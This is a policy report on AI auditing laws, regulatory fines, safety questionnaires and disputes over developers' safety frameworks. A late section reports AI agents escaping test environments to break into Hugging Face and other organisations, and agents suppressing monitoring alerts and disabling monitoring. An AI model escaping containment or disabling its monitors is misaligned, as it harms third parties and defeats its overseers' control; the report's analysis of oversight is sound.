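On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors, according to Mondaq's guide to the laws. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with California law on AI. They may not review their own earlier work, and must keep their reports and evidence for at least ten years. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration.

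The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary state credential for auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, an audit under this law is relevant to the case but does not decide it. This gives developers a reason to buy an audit, but it could weaken deterrence if a superficial audit reduced what a company expected to pay in court. The discounts for compliance programmes that Admati and colleagues studied carry a similar risk. The effect will depend on how much evidence the state requires these auditors to examine.

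Newsom then issued an executive order on 18 September, bringing forward the deadlines for implementing the two laws and asking national experts to recommend stronger measures. These included placing auditors inside frontier developers to verify safety frameworks and risk assessments, and creating a "kill switch" that the government could verify. The resulting report, published in November, called for mandatory independent testing, but it is not binding on developers.

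The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 doesn't bind AI developers either. A company that breaks it mainly risks its reputation and its relations with the government. But a company that falsely claims in public to follow the accord might violate SB 53 if the claim misleads people about how it manages catastrophic risk.

| Rule | What the developer states | To whom | Who may check it | Highest penalty for a false statement | Date of effect |
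|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, risk summaries for new models and internal use | Public; Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general, through a lawsuit | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar, plus ownership and contact details | Public; new state office | Attorney general; new state office for disclosure statements | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for disclosure statements | 1 January 2027 |
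| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to New York, plus audit results | Public; emergency management agency; attorney general | Independent auditor every year; attorney general | Same as New York | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, risk assessments, answers to requests | European Commission; public for training summaries | European Commission, including through its own tests | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
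| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing, unless it chooses an audit | Its auditor | Registered or state-credentialed auditor | None set for developers; auditors can lose registration | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitments | White House; public | External auditors | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |

### What the fines can deter

Suppose again that the invented developer would save $10 million by skipping its tests for biological weapons risks, so only an expected loss above $10 million would deter it. Assume for now that its only loss is the fine and that it always pays the maximum.

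In California, a developer that gained $10 million from one violation would still be $9 million ahead after paying the $1 million fine, even if it were certain to be caught. Better checking therefore cannot make the fine alone deter the violation. The Illinois audit's main limit is the same, because the audit may greatly increase the chance of detection, but the fine for a first violation is still at most $1 million. The audit's deterrent effect would have to come largely from what customers, courts and other regulators do with its findings.

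A developer that skipped the tests could have committed up to three violations by failing to follow its framework, making a false statement about this, and publishing a risk report that does not meet the law's requirements. If courts in all three states treated these as separate violations, and the second and third as later ones, the maximum fines would be $3 million in California and $7 million each in New York and Illinois. It is not yet clear whether courts will count them this way.

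| Fine that the developer risks | Maximum | Detection probability needed to deter a $10 million saving |
|---|---|---|
| One violation in California | $1 million | Not possible |
| One repeat violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | Not possible |
| Three violations in each of the three states | $17 million | About 59% |
| One repeat violation under New York's original limits | $30 million | About 33% |
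| EU fine on a turnover of $40 billion | $1.2 billion | About 0.8% |

The EU calculation looks very different because the maximum fine grows with the company's turnover. At 3% of a $40 billion turnover, the maximum is $1.2 billion, so a chance of about 0.8%, or 1 in 120, of paying the full amount would be enough to offset a $10 million saving. The law does less to deter a small developer. A company with a turnover below €500 million faces a maximum of €15 million, so offsetting a €10 million saving would require a detection probability of about 67%.

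A fine that grows daily could also reach the threshold. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a federal bill with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation could therefore bring a fine of up to $30 million, the same as the maximum for a repeat violation under New York's original limits.

Small state fines can still help deter a developer when added to other losses. In the earlier example without the questionnaire, a 19% chance of discovery left the developer with an expected loss of $9.5 million, just too little to deter it. Adding a $1 million fine raises the expected loss to about $9.7 million, which is still too little, but adding a $3 million fine raises it to about $10.1 million, which is just enough.

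The largest companies may also save more than $10 million by skipping the tests. A developer with an annual turnover of $40 billion takes in that much in a little over two hours. If finishing the tests would delay a launch and cost $200 million, the EU's maximum fine would deter a false answer only if the chance of receiving it were about 17% or higher. The state fines, even combined, would be far too small to deter one.

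### From the maximum fine to the expected one

A company will probably be fined less than the maximum. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of a breach, take account of commitments under the Code of Practice, and keep the fine proportionate. One false answer about one test may therefore cost far less than 3% of turnover. The American fines also depend on the severity of the violation.

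In the EU, the Commission can fine a company for a false answer only if it notices that the answer is false and shows intent or negligence. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond, and the Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Suppose the Commission discovers one false answer in ten and fines half of the companies it catches $30 million each. The expected loss per false answer is then $1.5 million, whereas assuming the maximum fine after every discovery would give $120 million.

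A fine well below the maximum can be enough if the Commission is willing to impose it. With a 5% chance of discovery and punishment, a fine above $200 million would deter the $10 million breach. That is 0.5% of the larger developer's turnover, or one-sixth of the legal limit. A restriction on selling the model in the EU could cost the company more than the fine.

Developers' expectations will depend partly on what regulators do first. The European Commission calls technical discussions with companies the AI Office's "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. These discussions may help officials find mistakes, because a company can be more open when it doesn't expect an immediate fine, but they also lower the chance that a breach leads to a penalty. Euractiv reports that some developers did not receive the August questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with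 them.

Arab48 notes that those questions do not in themselves establish a breach or impose a sanction. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred and what the companies had changed in response. That request did not impose a fine either. An open letter that Uuk summarises urges the EU to follow up with model evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. It also calls for the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the law's most demanding duties rest on their own declarations.

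Companies cannot face penalties under the new laws in New York and Illinois before January 2027. California's attorney general has been able to sue under SB 53 since January 2026. How often the attorney general sues may affect how carefully developers check their claims more than the maximum fine does.

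## How do AI developers respond to voluntary questionnaires?

Many AI developers leave voluntary questionnaires unanswered, and those that reply tend to describe their policies in general terms. The organisations that send the questionnaires can't impose fines, as the European Commission can, and they mostly take the answers on trust. The questionnaires have led companies to publish more, at least for a time, but there is much less evidence that any company now tests or secures its models differently because of them.

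### Who answers

The questionnaire with the most official backing comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the Group of Seven (G7) large economies began in 2023 and which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, launched the questionnaire so that companies could report how they apply the code. Its 39 questions cover topics such as how a company identifies risks, protects its systems and handles incidents. The OECD publishes the companies' reports.

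Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, counted 24 reports by late November 2025, nine from Japan and seven from the United States. There is no response rate, because any eligible organisation may report, but fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had joined a task force to help develop the framework submitted a report. The 24 reporting organisations included telecommunications operators, consultancies and three firms with fewer than ten employees, so only some build advanced models.

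The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades leading AI companies on safety twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, it emailed 35 questions to nine companies. Sixteen were about whistleblowing, and the rest covered outside testing before release, the use of models inside the company, and safety teams. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. It was xAI's first refusal since the index began.

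Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 indicators for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and have twice changed the developers' part in it. In 2023 they gathered public information on ten companies themselves and let the companies dispute the scores. In 2024 they asked companies to write their own reports, which could include unpublished information. In the newest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues again asked for reports, but only seven companies agreed. The researchers wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, from public documents with help from an AI agent.

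| Questionnaire | Edition | Companies asked | Companies that answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima framework | First round, to November 2025 | Open to all eligible organisations | 24 | None |
| AI Safety Index | Summer 2025 | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| AI Safety Index | Winter 2025 | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| AI Safety Index | Summer 2026 | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| Transparency Index | 2024 | 19 | 14 | 74% |
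| Transparency Index | 2025 | 23 | 7 | 30% |

The safety index covers so few companies that one of them can change its response rate by more than ten percentage points. The fall in participation in the transparency index is harder to attribute to chance. Half of the companies that reported in 2024 did so again in 2025, seven in all, and no new ones joined. Some of those that didn't return may no longer have qualified, since the researchers excluded companies that had released no model that year.

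Stability AI and Zhipu AI did not reply to the researchers. Seven companies declined, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third argued that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers in the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell to businesses.

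### How much the answers reveal

The Hiroshima reports run from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. A customer comparing two suppliers may therefore find a general policy in one report and a specific test in the other. Bogen and colleagues also found that most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Companies described safety tests but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show how well the tests worked.

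Part of the problem was that many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?" and did not require details. The invented developer from the earlier examples could truthfully answer that it tests its models for biological weapons risks before release, without naming the version it tested, giving the result or admitting that it once skipped the test.

Bogen and colleagues observe that some developers of large models gave less specific answers and relied on documents they had already published, even though they face heavy public scrutiny and have the staff to respond. About a third of all the reports linked extensively to outside pages. A link is a poor record because the company can later edit or delete the page.

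A better-designed questionnaire can improve companies' answers. For the 2025 transparency index, the researchers tightened many of the indicators and gave companies an example of a satisfactory answer to each. The replies became more specific and more alike, and IBM used the examples' format for almost all of its answers. For risk testing, IBM included its numerical results in the report instead of referring to another document.

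The researchers also contacted the companies again after a first round of scoring. The companies corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 19 of the 100 indicators, which raised their scores by about ten points. A company's first answer may therefore leave out a good deal that it would disclose if asked again.

Companies also became more open about refusing to disclose information. Amazon acknowledged that it did not make the information public for 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged this for 30. Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27. Google sometimes gave more specific reasons, for instance that figures on computing power could reveal trade secrets or help someone reverse-engineer its models.

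The OECD revised the Hiroshima framework in May 2026, mainly to make reporting easier for small firms. The new version has more closed questions, and model developers, application developers and companies that only use AI now receive somewhat different questions (Alliancy, *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*). More than 50 companies have pledged to complete it (IT-Online, *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, 2026), compared with 25 reports in the first round (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*).

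Closed questions should make the reports easier to compare, and a "yes" is easier to prove false than a paragraph about the company's values. But a company with one part-time tester and a company with a hundred could tick the same box. Bogen and colleagues had recommended a mix of closed and open questions, with prompts for details such as who can decide in a high-risk situation and how independent the safety team is from the product team.

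### Who checks the answers

The Future of Life Institute writes that it "cannot independently verify individual company claims" and must assume that official reports are truthful, which it considers a significant limitation given the stakes. It does use other evidence alongside the companies' answers, including press investigations, test results and outside research. In 2026 it also began asking companies about their financial and other ties to the outside evaluators they name, so that reviewers could judge the evaluators' independence.

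This comparison can expose a gap between a company's written policy and its practice. The institute's reviewers found the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but thought Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a person from criticising the company. Sixteen questions about policy might not have revealed that enforcement.

Two researchers score every indicator in the transparency index separately and then settle their differences. They agreed on 89% of the scores in 2025, which is good evidence that they apply the criteria consistently. But the criteria concern whether a company has disclosed enough, not whether the disclosure is true. When a company supplies a fact it has never published, the researchers may have nothing to check it against.

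Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies state which parts of their Hiroshima reports an independent auditor has reviewed, when, and with what findings. Without this, readers can't tell an audited answer from one that a communications department wrote quickly.

A dishonest answer still carries some risk. The OECD and the institute publish the answers, so a former employee could recognise a false one. A false public statement about catastrophic risk might also break California's law.

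### More disclosure, or safer practice?

A company that publishes its existing whistleblowing policy has changed its disclosure but not its practice. It changes its practice if it rewrites the policy so that staff can take a concern to a regulator without losing their shares. In either case, an outsider may see only a new document on the company's website.

There is fairly strong evidence that questionnaires change what companies disclose. When the transparency index researchers first asked companies for reports in 2024, the companies released new information on an average of almost 17 indicators, and every company also assessed in 2023 published something new. The average score rose from 37 to 58. Much of this rise came from the new method, because companies now reported facts that the researchers could not have found the year before. Several, for example, clarified that they did not use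 human labour to create training data, which may already have been true in 2023.

Sixteen companies promised the Biden administration to protect their models against theft, but 11 had published nothing about this by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their measures, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of these disclosures. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The disclosures also aren't evidence that models became harder to steal, since a company could describe safeguards it had put in place years earlier.

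Companies can also stop disclosing information. OpenAI named its provider of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, stopped reporting the energy it used for training. Companies commit to little by answering a questionnaire if they can withdraw an answer after a year without explanation.

Documented changes in practice are harder to find, and the clearest ones are in how companies handle reporting. After the 2024 transparency index, companies set up internal processes for preparing disclosures. Participants in the Hiroshima framework told the OECD that the exercise helped them coordinate internally and clarify who was responsible for what (*Shaping trustworthy AI*). But these accounts come from companies that chose to take part, and they don't establish that any model became safer.

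The whistleblowing questions have had limited success so far. Z.ai answered the summer 2026 survey and had appeared in the previous edition, yet the institute still recommends that it establish and publicise a whistleblowing policy. Companies have published fuller safety frameworks, but the institute notes that they did so as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached, so the law explains those documents at least as well as the survey does.

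The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger limit. All four still completed the 2026 survey. The prospect of a grade did not prevent these changes, though the companies might have gone further if nobody had been grading them.

Comparing companies that answer questionnaires with those that don't can't show whether questionnaires make companies more open, because companies choose whether to answer. In the 2025 transparency index, the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the six others averaged 25. Writing a report raises a company's score directly, since the company can add unpublished facts. But the reporting companies also averaged 4.6 points against 3.5 on six indicators based on public material, such as terms of use, so they were probably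 more open to begin with.

### The cost of staying silent

A company that ignores the safety index survey directly loses a small part of its grade. Whether it answered is one of ten indicators in the information-sharing category, which is one of six categories. The institute's seven expert reviewers choose their own weights, but if they weighted the ten indicators equally, answering would account for one-sixtieth of the overall grade, or about 0.07 points out of 4.3.

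The indirect loss could be larger, because the answers also serve as evidence for other indicators. A company with a good but unpublished whistleblowing policy gets credit for it only if it discloses it. A company without such a policy has less to gain from answering, and the Future of Life Institute concedes that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. The companies that a regulator would most want to hear from therefore lose the least by not answering.

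All five companies that answered the questionnaire in summer 2026 received higher overall scores than the four that didn't, with averages of about 1.8 and 0.6. But the lowest-scoring company that answered, Z.ai, scored 0.88, and the highest-scoring company that didn't, Alibaba Cloud, scored 0.87. xAI fell from a D to an F in the edition for which it stopped answering. Reviewers also found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, so its grade might have fallen anyway.

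Companies lost even less by not reporting to the transparency index. Anthropic did not write a report, but it commented on the one that the researchers prepared. It scored 46, ahead of Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which had all written their own. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia declined and received no score, so they avoided the risk of a bad one.

A low score matters only if somebody acts on it, and neither index measures whether companies lose customers or staff over one. Wan and colleagues suspect that the largest developers want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little reason to aim for the top. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored on average more than twice as high as those that serve both businesses and consumers, perhaps because business customers take on some of the model's risks and ask about them. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58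 para 40 pontos* (2026) suggests that buyers use the index to decide what to ask a supplier. If large customers did this routinely, a developer could lose a contract by leaving a questionnaire unanswered.

Bogen and colleagues surveyed people in the AI field and found that about half had heard of the Hiroshima framework but did not know it in detail. They recommend that governments and large buyers consider developers' reports under the framework when awarding contracts, which would put developers that do not report at a disadvantage.

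Companies may resist questionnaires that rank or compare them. In interviews with University of Tokyo researchers, participants objected to a proposal to rank or score the Hiroshima reports, and Bogen and colleagues expect some companies to resist comparisons that would expose their weaknesses. The transparency index publishes a ranking, and its response rate fell from 74% to 30% in the year that the researchers made the questions stricter, though it isn't clear that the stricter questions caused the fall. Organisers who rely on goodwill still have to consider that harder questions may leave fewer companies willing to respond at all.

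## How often do AI developers' safety claims hold up when someone looks?

Researchers who compare AI developers' safety claims with public evidence can confirm about a fifth to a half of them, depending on how much proof they require. Outsiders cannot tell whether most of the rest are true. When critics have compared a developer's conduct with its written rules, the two sides have tended to argue about what the rules meant.

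### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on AI safety from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the 16 companies had kept them. The commitments don't define success, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators that use the commitments' own words. One indicator is whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses (red-teaming). A company earned that point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it did.

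Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

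| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on capabilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing safety information with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

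Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals a copy of them can run the model. The paper gives two averages for protecting weights because it scores Palantir at 0% in one place and 100% in another. The score for labelling is high partly because companies that make no audio or image models got those points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

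The results on red-teaming matter most for a claim like the invented developer's. Seven companies showed that they attack their own models, and eight showed that they have outsiders do it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every kind of risk in the commitment, including biological weapons.

A score of 53% could understate how many of their promises companies kept, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company could protect its weights very well and still score zero for that if it didn't publish how. The scores could also be too high, because Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection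 of child abuse material.

The researchers came closest to finding false claims when they compared their scores with companies' own accounts of their compliance. Meta claimed that publishing material about its models met its commitment to share information, but the researchers gave points only for sharing beyond publication. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for outsiders who find security flaws, but didn't say that the programme covered its AI systems. Both companies had taken real steps but claimed more for them than the researchers would accept.

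The study can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, for example, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway.

### Claims that nobody outside can check

Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined developers' statements about their models rather than their promises. It took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and assessed whether a reader could confirm each one using only the information released with it. Only 21%, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The others mostly failed because the wording was ambiguous, the test was not fully described, or outsiders lacked access to what they would need to repeat the test.

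Chaudhury presents the work as a proof of concept, and the sample is small. Even if he had picked the claims at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 33%. The claims cover performance and reliability as well as safety.

Safety claims may be harder to check than other claims. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims from 24 benchmark reports and 68 model cards, which are documents describing models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Mahule rated 38% of all the claims as well supported and 20% as unsubstantiated, with the rest in between. For safety claims, the figures were 26% and 28%. But anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, so these figures may not apply to the few frontier developers.

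An unverifiable claim may still be true. Suppose two developers publish the same sentence about their biological tests and keep the details confidential. One ran the tests carefully and the other never ran them. Chaudhury's method would put both claims among the 79% that failed. The percentage therefore can't be used to estimate how many developers lie, but it does bear on deterrence. If readers can't tell the two developers apart, the dishonest one has little to fear from readers and must be deterred by something else, such as an employee who might talk.

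Naming an outside evaluator may add little support to a safety claim. Brundage and colleagues report that system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models, frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods. Some evaluators publish more detail themselves, but this varies between audits.

### Disputes over safety frameworks

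A safety framework gives outsiders something definite to compare with a developer's behaviour. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has used published frameworks to accuse several developers of breaking their own rules. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote on the group's behalf, describes three of these disputes. The account is therefore the accuser's, but it includes the companies' replies.

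In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against misalignment, meaning a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI announced in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

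OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant these safeguards to apply only to models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to evaluate. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who both write about AI safety, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released. Under OpenAI's reading, the safeguards may never come into force, because they depend on an ability nobody can measure.

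The dispute with Google was about whether an update counted as a new model. In the same month, Google released a version of its "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations when an update materially increases performance. A spokesperson first said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. Google later added that further evaluations had shown the launch to be safe.

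Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week after the update, with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, which would make the first answer wrong. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. If Google did run the further evaluations, it may have kept its promise to test, although outsiders could not see the results.

xAI had a more precise rule. In August 2025 it published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, which Gallagher places just below the limit. That could mean that the rule made xAI improve the model, or that the company had learned to aim for the number.

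In all three disputes, the critics relied on public documents, and the company disputed the scope or meaning of the rule more than its own conduct. A light auditor with the same documents would have found the same discrepancies and would then have had to decide whose reading was right. The precise figure in xAI's rule left no doubt about the result, but xAI could still argue about which models the rule covered. None of the three companies faced a penalty in Gallagher's account. The OpenAI and Google disputes arose after California's law made it an offence for a large developer to break its published framework, but Gallagher argues that a $1 million fine does little to deter companies of their size.

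### Easier promises

A developer can also make its safety claims easier to satisfy by weakening its own rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause development if it could not meet its safety requirements. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

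Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote in a passage that Gallagher quotes that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Anthropic's own staff had to judge whether a model was dangerous, and finding that it was would have forced a very expensive slowdown. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

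His account suggests that a strict rule can make a developer's statements less reliable when the developer checks itself. Suppose the invented developer replaces "we will not release a model that exceeds the margin" with "we will consider further safeguards if a model exceeds the margin". Its testers can now report a bad result without stopping the launch, so they may report it more honestly. The public gets a more trustworthy statement but less protection. The developer can truthfully attest that it followed its framework even when it releases a model the old rule would have stopped.

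A company can also keep two sets of rules. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with defined levels of risk but no binding measures attached to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic followed the framework, because the company designed it to be easy to pass.

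OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who called this "moving the goalposts" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. But the changes are a matter of public record, and they make it harder to measure honesty over time. If a regulator found that 60% of developers complied with their frameworks one year and 80% the next, the developers might have become more careful, or they might have weakened their frameworks.

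### When the company does not know

Some safety claims are wrong because the company does not yet know what its own systems did. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, and *Fortune*'s coverage of it date the attack to 11–13 July. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. On 17 July, an OpenAI manager could have signed, in good faith, a false statement that the company's test models had stayed inside their test environment.

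Anthropic also said in July that its Claude models had left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. According to Anadolu Agency, these incidents dated back to April. Anthropic may have known about them for some of that time before disclosing them. But a company statement covering April to June could have been wrong without anyone there intending to mislead.

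Liability for false statements does little about errors that nobody has noticed, and a reporting deadline may not help either. California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, according to National Law Review, so the deadline doesn't apply to incidents a company misses because it isn't looking. After the July incidents, OpenAI asked the state to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, Engadget reports. A duty to monitor would give the person who signs a safety statement better evidence for it.

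Monitoring records may be incomplete. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A light audit that relied only on the company's summary of its logs could therefore repeat any mistake the company made because the logs were incomplete.

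### A safety claim in court

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, his office says OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive.

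The difference between error and fraud may matter here. If OpenAI missed the signs, its assurances could have been honest mistakes. But Bonta's office alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had worked extensively and transparently to understand the problem, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. No court has tested the allegations.

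Bonta's claims rest on public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law. Press reports of the suit mention no claim under SB 53. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct, which could cost the company far more than SB 53's maximum fine. If he wins, false public assurances may be riskier for developers than the fines in the AI laws suggest.

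The case also suggests that getting answers from a company is hard even with legal force. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September. The complaint says the company responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and has not answered detailed questions about at least 80 incidents in which it admits losing control of its agents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. The attorney general opened his investigation after the attack became public, so the case shows what can happen to a company after a visible failure, but it provides no evidence that anyone would have questioned OpenAI's assurances if its agents had stayed inside their test environment.

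### New York City's rule on hiring software

New York City has a longer record of enforcing an AI disclosure rule, though it applies to employers rather than AI developers. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers to hire an independent auditor every year to test for racial and gender bias in any software they rely on heavily to screen applicants or employees. An employer must post the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

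A few months after the law took effect, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice. The sample consisted largely of companies that had hired Cornell University graduates, so other employers may have behaved differently.

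These low numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers software only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does. Two companies could use the same program but have different duties because they give it different weight in their decisions. An employer without a posted audit may have no such software, may have decided the law doesn't apply, or may be breaking it. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this state, in which an outsider can confirm compliance but not a breach.

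They also emailed the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York City to comply. That is a real change in behaviour, though whatever replaced the software may or may not have been better for applicants.

The audits that employers did post showed few signs of discrimination. They reported impact ratios, which compare how often the software selects people from one group with how often it selects people from the most favoured group. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. In a related study, however, people in the audit industry said that many such tools, if not most, fell below 0.8. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then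 declined to post it.

Employers had a reason not to publish their audit results. The city's law does not penalise a bad result, but publishing one could help a federal regulator or an applicant sue the employer for discrimination. A lawyer might therefore advise a client that breaking the disclosure rule was the smaller risk. The earlier argument that buyers treat silence as a bad sign also fails here, because applicants don't know which employers are withholding an audit.

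The state laws on frontier AI define their scope mainly by computing power and revenue, so AI developers have less room to deny that a law covers them. But a developer still has to judge whether it has changed a model substantially enough to require a new report. Google's dispute over Deep Think involved a similar judgement under the company's own framework.

Weak enforcement further lowered the risk to employers of staying silent. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, between July 2023 and June 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt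 report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits, and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the bias auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so much of the difference probably came from how carefully each read the documents.

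If all 17 were real violations, the department caught about 6% of them, close to the 5% of breaches that the questionnaire exposed in the invented developer's case. The maximum fine for one violation lasting a full year is $547,500. At a 6% chance of being caught, the expected fine is roughly $32,000, which an employer may well prefer to the risk of a discrimination lawsuit. The chance of being caught was presumably lower for an employer that had posted nothing, since the department reviewed only companies with published audits.

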